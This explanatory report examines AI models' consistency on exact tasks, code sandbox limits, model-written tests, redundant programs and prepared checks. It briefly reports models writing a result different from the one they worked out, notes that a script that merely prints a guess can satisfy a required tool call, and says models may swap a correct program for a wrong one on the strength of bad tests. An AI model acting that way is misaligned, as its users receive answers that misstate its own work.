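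For the five best models, this chance averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Their single-try accuracy averaged 96.9%, so if errors were independent, the chance would be only 0.969¹⁶, or about 60%. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer can fix errors only on questions the model sometimes gets right.

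Few of these failures were on tasks involving text and symbols. The five best models averaged 96.4% on the sixteen-attempt measure in the category that includes arithmetic, sorting and string editing, compared with 78.6% on questions about images. The counting questions were about objects in pictures, so they are weak evidence about how well models count letters.

The strong results on symbols depended on thinking time, however. With thinking set to low, GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 98.3% to 57.2% in that category and Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, although Gemini 4 Neon barely changed. Small models were much less consistent even at high settings, and GPT-6 Luna reached 30.0%. A judge model labelled 132 cases, mostly from small models, in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure in text. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result but then wrote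 a different one.

Ordinary questions should be easier than this selection of past failures. People working without tools got 90.8% of the base questions right on a single try.

Using code doesn't guarantee consistency, because a model that writes a new script for each request can still write a wrong one after several correct ones. For a recurring job, software can save a script that someone has checked and rerun it on new data. This removes the variation between attempts, but not any mistakes the check missed.

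### What the products allow

The sandbox also limits what code can do. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, Google's *Code execution* and an OpenAI technical reference that lists the network settings. These documents are for developers, and the companies' chat products may have different limits. A dash means that the documents give no figure.

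| Limit | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run time | – | 90 seconds per block of code, in the mode where code can call other tools | 30 seconds |
| Memory | 1 GB, or up to 64 GB for a higher price | 5 GB | – |
| Network | Off, or only domains on the developer's list | Off | – |
| Files | Many types, including spreadsheets, PDFs and images | Many types, with 5 GB of disk space | Best with text and CSV; must fit in the model's context |
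| Lifetime of a session | Ends after 20 minutes without use | 30 days | – |

These limits matter for searches and large files, but not for a letter count or a multiplication, which takes a tiny fraction of a second. The Game 24 search with six numbers, at up to 31 seconds, could slightly exceed Google's time limit. A document too long for the model's context can't be passed to Google's tool as a single file, so a developer would have to split it first.

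When an OpenAI session ends, its files and variables are lost. Anthropic starts a new container for each request unless the developer asks to reuse an earlier one. A script that uses a variable from a lost session or earlier container will crash, which at least makes the problem visible. Google lets the model rewrite its code up to five times after an error.

### Requiring code for certain tasks

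A developer can raise c directly by making the model call the tool, which OpenAI supports with the setting `"tool_choice": "required"`. Anthropic says that Claude answers simple arithmetic without code, and advises users to ask for code explicitly in borderline cases.

In the earlier experiments, requiring code or a calculator brought GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B to 100% on multiplication, but it lowered GPT-4o's score on Date Understanding and nearly halved Mistral Small 3.1's score on GSM-Hard. It therefore makes sense to require a tool only for types of task where tests show that s is greater than t for the model in use, such as counting, long arithmetic and editing by position. Even then, the requirement guarantees only that the model calls the tool, and a program that just prints a guess would meet it.

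### Tests with known answers

Testing a program on small cases can expose a mistake, but how well this works depends heavily on who supplies the expected answers. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write programs for standard programming exercises, kept faulty ones, and had the models write tests. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them after the faulty code, compared with 25% when it wrote them before any code. This is probably because the model reads the faulty program when it writes the tests and takes the program's behaviour as correct. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help.

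Both rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues chose subtle faults. They dropped programs that failed more than half of the reference tests, then kept the hardest remaining fault for each exercise. An obvious mistake in a letter count would be easier to catch.

Models seem to have more trouble stating the right output for a test than choosing a useful input. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), models' programs scored up to 5% higher on inputs the model chose than on the official tests when a correct program supplied the expected outputs, and up to 40% higher when the model supplied the outputs too. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that model-written tests detected at most about 30% of faults, even when the model received inputs that triggered the fault and a description of the intended behaviour.

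Tests can also reject a correct program. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write tests for changes to software projects, using only the written request for each change. Depending on the model, the tests rejected 13% to 84% of wrong programs, but they passed the correct human-written program only 30% to 56% of the time. Some tests did not run. A model that relies on such tests may replace a good program with a bad one.

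Expected answers from a person or another reliable source avoid this problem, but a few tests still leave rare faults undetected. If a program fails on a share f of inputs, it passes n random tests with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ.

A program that fails on one input in a thousand passes all of 200 random tests 82% of the time. Tests find more errors when they cover unusual cases, such as an empty string, capital letters, overlapping matches, or a length that is not a multiple of three.

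### A second program

Another safeguard is to write a second program separately and compare the outputs. If the first program is wrong with probability e, and the second gives the same wrong answer in a fraction r of those cases, the comparison misses an error in a fraction e·r of all cases.

The value of a second program depends almost entirely on r, the chance that it gives the same wrong answer when the first program is wrong. Suppose each program is wrong 2% of the time (e = 2%). If the programs fail independently, and two wrong answers match one time in ten, r is 0.2% and comparing the answers misses about 4 errors in 100,000 answers. If the second program repeats the first one's mistake half the time, the comparison misses 1 error in 100 answers.

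In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) measured such shared failures by repeating a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson. In the original experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, based on radar points and a long list of geometric conditions. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict.

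Ron and colleagues had AI coding agents write programs from the same specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed 200 random tests with known answers. They then ran those 48 on a million new inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

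Combining programs still reduced failures. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs per million, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. About two thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures. But if failures had been independent, the average for three would have been below one per million, so shared mistakes removed most of the potential benefit.

### Why two programs can share a misreading

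Suppose a user asks how many letters "ice cream" has, expecting 8, but the model interprets "letters" as characters, including the space. Its first program uses `len("ice cream")` and prints 9. Its second counts the characters one at a time in a loop and also prints 9. Comparing the results would reveal a counting error in either program, but it doesn't reveal the misreading, because both programs count the space.

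*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes the same problem for a program and its tests. If both follow the same wrong interpretation, the program passes the tests but doesn't do what the user wanted. Having a separate agent write the second version helps only if that agent doesn't read the first agent's code or explanation. Even then, two copies of one model have the same training and may make the same assumption.

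Using a different model helps less than it might seem to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often give the same wrong answer, especially when both come from the same company or both are accurate. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, 15 of 18 models from three companies failed the same variant of one spatial question but mostly solved the other three variants.

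*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) puts a number on this for rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers to the same question had a correlation ρ of about 0.91 when they came from one model and 0.59 when they came from different models. With a correlation of ρ between every pair, n answers are worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Thirty answers from different models are therefore worth about 1.65, and thirty from one model about 1.1. These were small models that estimated quantities without writing code, so the correlations for programs may be quite different. The averages in this test also hide the errors that repetition does remove, such as an occasional miscopied digit.

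For an ambiguous question, it would probably be more useful to have the model write one program for each plausible reading. If the outputs differ, as 8 and 9 do here, the model can ask the user which reading they meant or give both answers with an explanation.

### Prepared checks

People who know the task can also write a check before the model writes anything. In *Rules to Tools*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving a DeepSeek model faulty scientific programs to repair. Every run included a written description of the requirements to check, such as an equation that the output must satisfy. In half of the runs, the model could also call a ready-made program that performed the check. In the other half, it had to write its own, with the same budget. The table shows how many repairs fully succeeded.

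| Set of tasks | Number of tasks | Written checks only | Prepared checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new set | 8 | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Second new set | 7 | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Earlier set | 12 | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Tasks used while developing the checks | 5 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Differential equations | 12 | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

The evidence for a benefit is weak. In the first set, the difference of 12.5 percentage points has a 95% interval from −12.5 to 43.75, so the prepared checks might have helped a lot or done harm. One task accounts for the whole average difference. Across the two new sets, the prepared and written checks tied on eleven of the fifteen tasks, while the prepared checks did better on three and the written ones on one. If either kind were equally likely to do better on each of the four untied tasks, a split at least this uneven would occur 62.5% of the time.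 The largest gain came on tasks that the researchers had already used to develop their checks, so it is a poor guide to new tasks.

It is also unclear whether the checks caused the gains. All fifteen starting programs in the new sets were faulty, but the prepared checks flagged only three. In two of the three tasks where results were better with the checks, the checks had found nothing wrong with the starting program. Running code took 87% more computing time across the two sets, and Ning and colleagues did not record how long the checks took to write.

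The prepared checks did avoid one weakness of model-written tests. In the second set, they raised no false alarms in 36 runs on programs known to be correct, and they caught all seven faults the researchers had planted. But a prepared check can be reliable for the property it measures and still miss other faults.

Checks for exact computation can be much simpler. Deleting every third character from a string of n characters must remove n/3 of them, rounded down, so the result for "strawberry" must have seven letters. The faulty program that counts positions from 0 leaves six, so it fails the check. But it passes on "abcdef" because it leaves four letters, the correct number, even though they are the wrong letters.
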